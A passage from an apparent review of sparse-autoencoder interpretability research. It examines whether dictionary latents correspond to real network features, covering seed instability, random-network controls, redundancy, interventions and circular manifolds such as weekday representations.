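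Average absorption rates reached about 35% in some dictionaries and rose with dictionary size and sparsity. These rates come from a single spelling task and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand. Dictionaries that are too small have the opposite problem, called hedging, in which one latent merges several correlated features. There may be no size at which every latent matches one feature.

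### New features and recombined ones

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries contain new features or recombine old ones. They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2. They then added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If an added latent improves the reconstruction, it supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary probably had that information already, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

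Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 879 had a close counterpart in the dictionary of 768, and 657 did not. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's error was 22% higher on inputs that activated this latent than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's was 13% higher. Smaller dictionaries therefore miss some information, and at least some of the additional latents do more than divide existing ones.

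Many of the other latents resembled one or more latents in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues illustrate how this could happen with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and each shape has six latents, and uses two at a time to describe a coloured shape. A larger dictionary with one latent for each of the nine combinations is sparser because it uses only one at a time, but its "blue square" latent represents nothing beyond what "blue" and "square" already represent together.

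To look for such combinations, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary, instead of on the network's activity. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. When a language model was given descriptions of the parts, it picked the correct original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

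Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing a size that suits the task. Their results are good evidence against treating the number of latents as a count of features, but weaker evidence that the network itself represents Einstein as a combination of parts. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Related features may also have overlapping directions because they have similar effects on the output, and an autoencoder could find shared parts in those directions even if the network used each feature as a whole. Shi and colleagues note that the test used only the dictionary's directions, without any activity data or interventions.

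Even the shorter list of 2,304 has three times as many directions as the layer has dimensions. But the researchers chose that number too.

A method that splits up the network's weights instead of its activity gives a more stable count. According to Shi and colleagues, Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) applied it to a small language model and varied the number of available components eightfold, but the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In the transcoders tested for comparison, larger dictionaries had more latents in use. The method requires that any combination of components marked unimportant can be removed without changing the output, which may discourage splitting. The trained version met this requirement only partly, since a deliberate search found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically. The components are pieces of weight matrices, so their number can't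 be compared directly with the number of features in a layer.

### Different random starting weights

If latents correspond to features of the network, another dictionary trained on the same activity should contain them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this with autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had 32,768 latents and learned from the activity of one layer of Pythia-160M on the same 8 billion tokens, in the same order.

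The order of the latents is arbitrary, so they paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For dictionaries of 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

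They then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia. On average, about 35% of the latents in one dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new dictionary, only about 1% would have no match. It therefore seems that training finds some latents nearly every time, while others depend heavily on the starting weights.

Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but some unshared ones also had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, but its similarity to the latent it was matched with in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

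The dictionaries may differ because the network has far more features than any of them can hold, so each contains a different selection. If each selection were an even sample from a fixed list, larger dictionaries would overlap more because each would cover more of the list. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less. This could still happen if the network has many rare features and each larger dictionary uses its additional latents for different ones. The latents found in every dictionary did tend to be the most frequently active, and those found in only one tended to be the rarest, although there were many exceptions.

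Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty shared more of their latents than TopK ones did, and longer training increased the overlap. Leask and colleagues found much more overlap on GPT-2, where 94% of the latents in one dictionary had a close counterpart in another. Those dictionaries had only 3,072 latents and used a sparsity penalty instead of TopK.

Shi and colleagues also describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that the stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable latents had weak individual effects, but they were concentrated in subspaces that reappeared from one dictionary to the next. This resembles the rotation problem in factor analysis, where the data determine a subspace but not the axes within it. In such cases, the subspace may belong to the network even if the individual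 latents don't.

### Good scores without the right features

Researchers can check a dictionary directly if they created the features themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated activity from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They tested four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity.

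When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs, found only 3 of the 3,200, while ordinary TopK found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in real networks, TopK found 43% and the other three found 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

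This test was demanding because the compressed-sensing formula k log(m/k) gives about 100 for these numbers, which is the full width of the layer. But the near-perfect TopK result shows that the activity contained enough information to identify the features when they were equally common. The other three methods reconstructed much of the activity using the wrong directions.

For trained language models, researchers use controls instead. One control is to train an autoencoder on a network that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with their weights replaced by random numbers. A language model described what activated each latent, and a judge then tried to tell from the description alone whether tokens were correctly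 marked as activating the latent. In many settings, the scores for random and trained networks were similar.

Latents from random networks can still be meaningful, because a random network gives each token its own vector. An autoencoder can therefore learn a latent for a single word, which is easy to describe. In another control, Heap and colleagues gave a token a new random vector each time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

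Heap and colleagues could distinguish the trained networks by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, this spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not grow in the same way. Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting latents responded to single tokens, and they could make little sense of the others. Heap and colleagues also found that the scores of trained and random networks differed more in small models than in large ones, which may explain why Bricken's control gave a clearer result.

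Board games allow a stricter test because the positions of the pieces are known. Shi and colleagues report a study by Karvonen and colleagues of transformers that read the moves of chess games. The best dictionaries from a trained network scored 0.85 out of 1 for reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for a random network, so their latents reflected something the network had learned. They still missed some of the available information, since linear probes reached 0.98.

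Korznikov and colleagues used a different control. They kept the trained network but restricted the autoencoder. In one version, they froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values. In a milder version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder could learn freely in both versions.

The milder version did almost as well as a fully trained autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B. Its descriptions were 88% accurate, compared with 90% for the fully trained one, and it scored 0.73 versus 0.72 on a test of editing facts. In one comparison, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%.

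The milder version could have learned a good deal about the network's features, because a cosine of 0.8 still allows a direction to turn by 37°. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, while two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

Completely fixed directions are a cleaner control, and they did worse on most of these tests. They explained 58% of the variance and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing. But when a probe used a single latent to detect a concept, they scored 0.70, the same as the trained autoencoder. With 73,728 latents, at least one may match a concept by chance, so success on this test is weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

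Shi and colleagues also point out that the trained autoencoders had a larger advantage when probes used five latents instead of one. In two other layers, the editing scores were near 0.5 for both trained and restricted autoencoders, so the scores couldn't show a difference. Makelov and colleagues also found that fixed random directions did much worse when only a few latents could be edited to change how a model completed a sentence. Korznikov and colleagues themselves present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method.

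### Controlling for chance matches

A researcher who searches tens of thousands of latents for one related to a concept will find some that match by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method for limiting false discoveries. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that has the same correlations with the other latents as the original but is generated without using the labels the researcher wants to predict.

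Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled as positive or negative, and the 512 most active of 32,768 latents from Pythia-70M. A classifier received these latents and a knockoff of each. Each latent's score was the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A latent with no information of its own about the label should be as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many large positive scores are due to chance.

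The method selects latents above a threshold t, chosen so that

(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ 0.1

This keeps the expected share of false discoveries to at most 10%. The threshold was 0.158, which selected 129 latents, about a quarter of those tested. For that many selections, the rule allows at most 11 scores of −0.158 or lower.

Enkhbayar describes the other three-quarters as noise or spurious correlations, but the test doesn't show that. A latent for Arabic script would probably fail a test about film reviews, even if it were real. A relevant latent can also fail because another latent carries the same information. The test's guarantee depends on how closely the latents follow a normal distribution, and sparse latents follow it poorly because they are often exactly zero.

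Passing the test doesn't show that the network uses the latent either. A latent for the word "awful" would probably pass, and an autoencoder could learn one from an untrained network. Knockoffs can help identify which latents are associated with a label, but they can't determine how many features a layer has.

### Redundant latents

Some of the latents in a large dictionary may be near-copies of each other. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the ideal dictionary for explaining a network's behaviour as a basis of atomic interpretable units. Concepts and latents should match one to one, with no concepts missing and no latents unused. Only a few latents should be active on any input, because an explanation with a thousand parts is too hard to follow.

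These requirements show what happens when the dictionary is the wrong size. Suppose a layer has 1,000 concepts at the level of detail the researcher wants. With 5,000 latents, at least 4,000 must go unused, duplicate another latent or divide a concept more finely than intended. With 500 latents, some concepts must be missing or share a latent. The right number depends on the chosen level of detail, so the framework doesn't specify it. This is consistent with Leask and colleagues' advice to fit the dictionary to the task.

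Zhang and Wang argue that the usual scores hide redundancy because they give every latent equal weight. They measured each latent's dominance, which is its share of the total latent activity on an input:

dominance of latent i = fᵢ / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

In dictionaries of about 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active latents accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activity on an input, and for more than 30% in some dictionaries. If all latents had equal shares, ten out of 4,000 would account for 0.25%.

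Across hundreds of autoencoders, the most dominant latents were harder to interpret than the rest and more likely to have nearly the same direction as another latent. An average over all the latents barely reflects this, because it gives each of the few dominant latents the same weight as each of the thousands of rare ones. More sparsity may make the problem worse. In GPT-2, sparser dictionaries had more dominant latents in 17 of 18 combinations of size and design.

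Rare latents can also seem better explained than they are. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but only on about 0.01% of tokens. About 90% of random 1,000-token samples would contain no token that activates it. A test based on such a sample couldn't show that a description mentioning only Socrates was incomplete.

These results are a reason to give less weight to the number of latents, but they don't show which latents matter to the network. Dominance measures a share of activity in the autoencoder, and a large share doesn't guarantee a large effect on the output.

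### Interventions on latents

Researchers can find out whether a network uses a latent only by changing the latent and observing the output, as Bricken and colleagues did with the latent for Arabic script. They can also use interventions to compare latents with neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Marks and colleagues (2025) of how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents explained most of the model's behaviour on this task, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. However, the researchers interpreted only smaller sets of latents, which explained much less. The model also failed badly without the part of its activity that the autoencoders couldn't reconstruct, so the latents don't fully account for the computation.

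Another result cited by Shi and colleagues shows that the number of latents can be misleading. Braun and colleagues (2024) examined the direction with the most variance at one point in a network. Replacing its value with one from another text had no effect on the output, except at the first token. An ordinary sparse autoencoder used 593 latents for this direction, while one trained to preserve the network's output used two. A sparse autoencoder can lower its reconstruction error by describing large variations in activity, whether or not the network uses them.

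Bal tested whether an autoencoder can find a feature's direction without having a latent that responds to the feature. The test used a toy network that represented 22 features in eight dimensions, and autoencoders with 128 latents. A feature counted as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity between its direction and a latent's direction was at least 0.90. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of 22 recovered features were what Bal calls causally inert, meaning the matching latent never activated when the feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one.

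A latent can match a feature's direction but stay silent when the feature is active. This can happen when two features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Suppose their directions are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a latent points along (1, 0). If the comparison ignores the sign, the latent matches both features perfectly. But when the second feature is active, the latent's reading is negative and the autoencoder sets it to zero. In poorly trained TopK autoencoders, a latent can also stay silent because other latents always have larger readings.

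"Inert" is slightly misleading, because some of these latents could still change the output. Removing a latent that is already zero does nothing, but adding or subtracting its direction can steer the feature very precisely. In five pairs of opposite features, Bal found latents that had no effect when removed but worked well for steering. A direction may therefore matter to the network even if removing its latent changes nothing, though successful steering doesn't show that the latent detects the feature.

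Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published autoencoder for GPT-2. Only seven had a matching latent by the same standard, and one of those latents was inert. The sample is too small to estimate how common the problem is in language models. A few latents were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, which suggests that looking for the nearest direction can be unreliable even in a large dictionary.

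### Useful, repeatable and used directions

A direction can be useful for describing activity, recur across dictionaries or be used by the network, but one of these properties does not imply the others. The latent for Supreme Court citations was easy to describe but did not recur across dictionaries. The direction with 593 latents was useful for reconstruction, but the network hardly used it. The unstable latents in stable subspaces may be different ways of describing something that the network uses.

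The evidence is strongest for the claim that the extra features are useful. Larger dictionaries reconstruct more of the network's activity, partly because they contain information that smaller ones miss, and people can describe many of their latents. But this is also the weakest claim, because autoencoders trained on random networks can produce similar results.

Although the percentages are low, far more directions than dimensions can recur when the autoencoder's starting weights change. In Pythia-160M, 42% of 32,768 latents is about 13,800, or 18 times the layer's 768 dimensions. In Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,072 is about 39,000, almost ten times the layer's 4,096 dimensions. There may be fewer separate features than repeatable latents, since several latents may divide one feature between them. Some latents may also reflect individual words in the text rather than anything the network learned.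 Repeating the comparison on an untrained network would help to show how many do.

Interventions are the only direct evidence that a network uses these directions, and so far they support the claim for particular latents. The tests of Arabic script, first letters and verb agreement each involved a small part of a dictionary, so none of them shows that a network uses more separate features than the layer has dimensions. To show that, researchers would need to change more than d latents in one layer and find that each has its own predictable effect. Even then, some of those latents could be different points along a single curved feature.

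## When a few continuous variables look like many features

A sparse dictionary has only straight directions, so it may need many to describe one curved feature. The simplest case is an angle, such as the direction an animal is facing. A layer can represent an angle θ in two dimensions as the point (cos θ, sin θ), so all the activity lies on a circle. Researchers call a curve or surface like this a manifold.

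### A circle in a sparse dictionary

PCA describes the circle exactly with two components, although there is only one variable, because θ determines both coordinates.

A dictionary with one active latent at a time needs a separate direction for each part of the circle. With n evenly spaced directions of length 1, each covers an arc of 360°/n. If a point is at an angle φ from the nearest direction, the best reconstruction has length cos φ and leaves a squared error of sin²φ. When all angles are equally common, the average error, as a share of the variance, is

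½ − (n/4π) sin(2π/n)

| directions | arc for each | average error, one active | largest error, one active | average L1 penalty, two active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 18% | 50% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 5.0% | 15% | 1.05 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.3% | 3.8% | 1.01 |
| 32 | 11.25° | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.003 |

Doubling the number of directions cuts the average error to about a quarter, but the error never reaches zero. If two latents can be active at once, four directions are enough for a perfect reconstruction, because two neighbouring directions can reproduce any point between them. Even then, the L1 penalty keeps falling towards its minimum of 1 as directions are added. Feature splitting therefore always lowers the training loss, even though the circle has no finer features to find, and the number of latents used for the circle depends on how many are available in the dictionary.

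Rotating all the directions together leaves the average error unchanged. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this freedom helps explain why dictionaries differ between training runs. Rotation around a circle can't explain the largest differences, though. If two runs each place eight directions evenly around the circle, each direction from one run can be paired with a direction from the other that is at most 22.5° away, a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. Dictionaries can differ more on manifolds with more dimensions.

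The result would be different if the activity took only seven positions on the circle. Seven directions, with one active at a time, would then reconstruct it perfectly, and an eighth would add nothing.

### Weekdays and months in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched language models for features like this. They first had to distinguish a two-dimensional feature from a pair of one-dimensional ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, or if it combines alternatives that are never active together, at least one of which has fewer dimensions. The three features in a plane from an earlier section are reducible because only one is active at a time. A continuous circle is not reducible, because knowing cos θ leaves only two possible values for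 sin θ.

An autoencoder should split a circle into many latents, with neighbouring ones pointing in similar directions. The researchers therefore grouped latents by direction, reconstructed the activity from one group at a time and looked at its shape. In GPT-2, they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the 20th century, each in calendar order. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for weekdays and months. The shape is closer to a cone than a circle, because another dimension represents the feature's intensity.

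Among 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of irreducibility. The researchers found few other examples they could interpret. They couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

The paper tests whether models use the circles by giving them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral 7B completed 31 and 125 correctly, and Llama 3 8B completed 29 and 143. GPT-2 completed only 8 and 10, even though it has the circles too.

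In the two larger models, the researchers moved the activity at the day or month word to a different day's or month's position on the circle, and set the rest of the activity at that word to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the model towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activity. At layer 8 of Mistral, using the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.01 on the model's scoring scale, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted to labelled examples.

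A position on the circle is therefore enough to specify the day or month in the question. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B then finds the answer by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 at layer 18, and later layers convert 14 to February. When the researchers copied this intermediate activity into the model while it processed an ordinary sum, it gave the predicted total, or oddly the total plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month.

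The same 28 neurons perform the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The model represents the total with circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps instead of every 12. The month circle is a real part of the representation, but its shape reveals little about how the model calculates the total.

It is also unclear whether positions between the named days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral, "very early" on a day shifted the activity towards the previous day, and "very late" shifted it towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) tested this more thoroughly in Llama-3.1-8B, and their results mostly suggest that the positions in between don't mean anything. When they moved the activity around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days.

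Clock times shifted the activity along the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activity halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of when an event would happen by at most about a minute. A move of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

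Ordinary web text didn't fill the gaps either. The activity for each day was widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days in the same way. Removing this common shift left seven separate clusters.

In this model, the weekday therefore looks like a variable with seven values rather than a continuous angle. Seven latents, one for each day, would describe it reasonably well, though a plain list of them would omit the calendar order that the circle preserves. Weekdays may not be typical, because they are discrete. Bhalla and colleagues found that the same model's output changed smoothly when they moved its activity along curves for colour and temperature. Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

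### Rings in the brain

Heading is a clearer case of a continuous variable, because an animal can face any direction. Each head-direction cell fires most when the animal faces one particular direction, which differs from cell to cell. In *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019) applied nonlinear dimensionality reduction to recordings of these cells in mice, without using any information about which way the animals were facing. The activity formed a ring both when the mice were awake and during REM sleep, when the cells' activity no longer follows the animal's heading.

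*Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* reports that the cells' preferred directions came out the same when position on such a ring replaced the measured heading. According to a review by Chen, Hua and colleagues (2026), *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, flies also have neurons that represent heading on a ring. The review adds that the activity of grid cells, which help animals track their location, lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where two angles specify a position.

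PCA can overestimate the number of variables. Suppose many head-direction cells have evenly spaced preferred directions and bell-shaped responses with a standard deviation of 30°. The first two components explain about 64% of the variance, the first four 92% and the first six 99%. A researcher who keeps enough components to explain 90% of the variance would report four dimensions, even though the cells' responses depend on only one variable, head direction.

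Each of these cells covers one arc, like the latents that a sparse autoencoder learns for a circle. An autoencoder trained on the cells' activity could divide the circle into more arcs than there are cells. Its dictionary would be overcomplete (m > d), but the cells would still represent only one variable, heading.

### Variables that combine

A critic of sparse autoencoders made a more general version of this argument in a forum discussion, using an imaginary network that draws animals. The first half turns a request into 50 numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. The second half draws the animal from those numbers alone.

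A sparse autoencoder trained on the second half might find a latent for giraffes, another for elephants and, with a larger dictionary, one for fat giraffes. These latents would be easy to interpret, but this part of the network has no variable for giraffes. Someone who understood the 50 variables could set them to draw a unicorn, even if the network had never been trained on one. Knowing only the latents for familiar animals wouldn't be enough to do that.

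The critic argues that useful variables tend to combine freely. Every animal has a size, so size isn't sparse, and any size can occur with any tail length. If each of the 50 variables had two levels, they could describe about 10¹⁵ animals, far more than any dictionary could list. Sparse latents may therefore reveal common combinations in the data, like Leask and colleagues' "blue square", instead of the variables the network computes with.

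Another participant replied that language models do far more than draw animals. A model may need separate sets of variables for animals, Latin grammar, computer code and political opinion, but any one passage uses only a few of these sets. Giving every variable its own dimension would take more dimensions than the layer has, and most of them would be unused at any moment.

With 1,000 tasks and 50 variables for each, for example, there would be 50,000 variables but only about 50 in use at a time. A layer of 4,096 units could represent them only in superposition. A dictionary of 65,536 latents would have about 65 for each task, which is enough for the 50 variables but not for 1,000 kinds of animal. The dictionary's limited size might therefore lead the autoencoder to learn the variables. With a million latents, there would be room for 1,000 kinds of animal, and this effect would largely disappear.

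The reply gives a good reason to expect more variables than units, but it relies on intuition about how many tasks a model has. It also doesn't show that individual latents match individual variables, because sparsity can't separate variables that are always active together, such as size and furriness.

The two positions are compatible if sparsity applies to groups of variables. Engels and colleagues propose a similar model, in which activity is the sum of many low-dimensional features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature can be a line, a circle or something more complicated.

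### Autoencoders with different assumptions

An ordinary sparse autoencoder could describe a circle with a small, fixed group of latents that together span its plane. Bhalla and colleagues tested whether this happens at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using five autoencoder designs and several kinds of manifold. They found that it generally doesn't, since the reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as they included more latents, well beyond the number of dimensions it spans. For calendar years, many latents responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

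They also found that grouping latents by how they activate together was a better way to find those that belong to one manifold than grouping them by direction, which may be why Engels and colleagues found so few examples. However, the comparison used only three latents for each of three concepts.

An encoder's design affects what it can find. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out which arrangement of concepts suits each design. One of the designs is JumpReLU, which sets readings below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

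| design | where a latent can respond | what it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | one side of a flat boundary | a flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | a range of directions | concepts differ in direction and all have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | a region around a learned point | concepts are far apart |

SpaDE, their own design, measures the distance from an activation vector to each of a set of learned points and turns these distances into latent values that add up to 1, with zeros for distant points. The number of active latents can vary between inputs.

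Hindupur and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder designs on clusters of points in a plane, some of which no straight line could separate from the rest. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored at most 0.5 out of 1 for picking out one of these clusters, while SpaDE scored 1. In a second test, five clusters each spanned between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when it had more active latents than the cluster had dimensions, while the other designs adapted better.

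SpaDE also had the most selective latents on DINOv2, an image model, with only 200 latents for the model's 768 dimensions. This is some evidence that the right geometry can matter more than a larger dictionary, although the test used only ten classes of image. SpaDE would still cover a circle with many local latents, so it doesn't solve the counting problem. Hindupur and colleagues also warn that its latents can become too specialized.

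Bilinear autoencoders can give a whole circle to one latent. An ordinary latent starts from a weighted sum of the units, while a bilinear latent can add up squared sums:

z = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)²

If v₁ and v₂ are the two axes of the circle's plane and both λs are 1, then z = cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 at every angle. The latent therefore responds equally to the whole circle, and researchers have to find the angle by projecting the activity onto the plane defined by v₁ and v₂. A sphere needs three squared terms instead of two.

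*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* compares three types of latent on a small Qwen 3.5 model. Latents with one squared term reconstructed the model's activity worst, those with a limited combination of terms did better, and unrestricted ones did best. More flexible latents should do better whatever the data look like, so this ranking alone is weak evidence for manifolds. Five dimensions captured most of the limited latents well, but the unrestricted latents used many more, so the restriction partly explains the low number.

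Autoencoders with different sparsity penalties agreed on only 15–50% of their individual latents, but the overall subspaces they identified agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Some latents had interpretable shapes, including one that placed uses of the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. The researchers had not yet tested whether changing these latents changed the model's output.

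### Variables, dimensions and directions

Activity that lies on a continuous circle has one underlying variable, the angle, and spans two dimensions, but a sparse autoencoder can represent it with as many directions as its dictionary size allows.

The number of variables is the most useful count for explaining a computation, because it is how many things can change independently. It is also the hardest count to establish. It isn't well defined unless we require some smoothness, since two numbers can be packed into one by alternating their digits.

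The number of dimensions measures how much space the representation occupies and what a linear readout can use. Directions are useful for finding and editing specific values, such as Wednesday, but counting them doesn't give the number of variables. Ivanitskiy and colleagues distinguish the number of features from the much larger number of patterns in which they can be active. A large dictionary may assign latents to these patterns.

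Suppose a layer of 512 units represents 100 separate circles. The circles need only 200 dimensions, so each can have its own plane, perpendicular to all the others. A dictionary with eight directions for each circle would have 800 latents, more than the number of units, even though the layer has no superposition. With 1,000 circles, the features would need 2,000 dimensions and would have to overlap. The dictionary would have 8,000 latents, eight times the number of variables, but the 1,000 variables would still outnumber the 512 units.

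Paulo and Belrose found 13,800 repeatable latents in a 768-dimensional layer. To explain these without superposition, with each feature in its own perpendicular subspace, features would have to split into about 18 latents per dimension, or 36 per circle, since a circle spans two dimensions. The weekday and month circles have only 7 and 12 named positions. Manifolds with more dimensions could account for more latents per dimension, so splitting remains a possible explanation.

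A better estimate would come from grouping the latents that describe the same feature and adding up the number of dimensions each group spans. In Bhalla and colleagues' model, a total above d means the features are in superposition. The estimate would depend on grouping the latents correctly, which Bhalla and colleagues consider possible but unreliable with current autoencoders.
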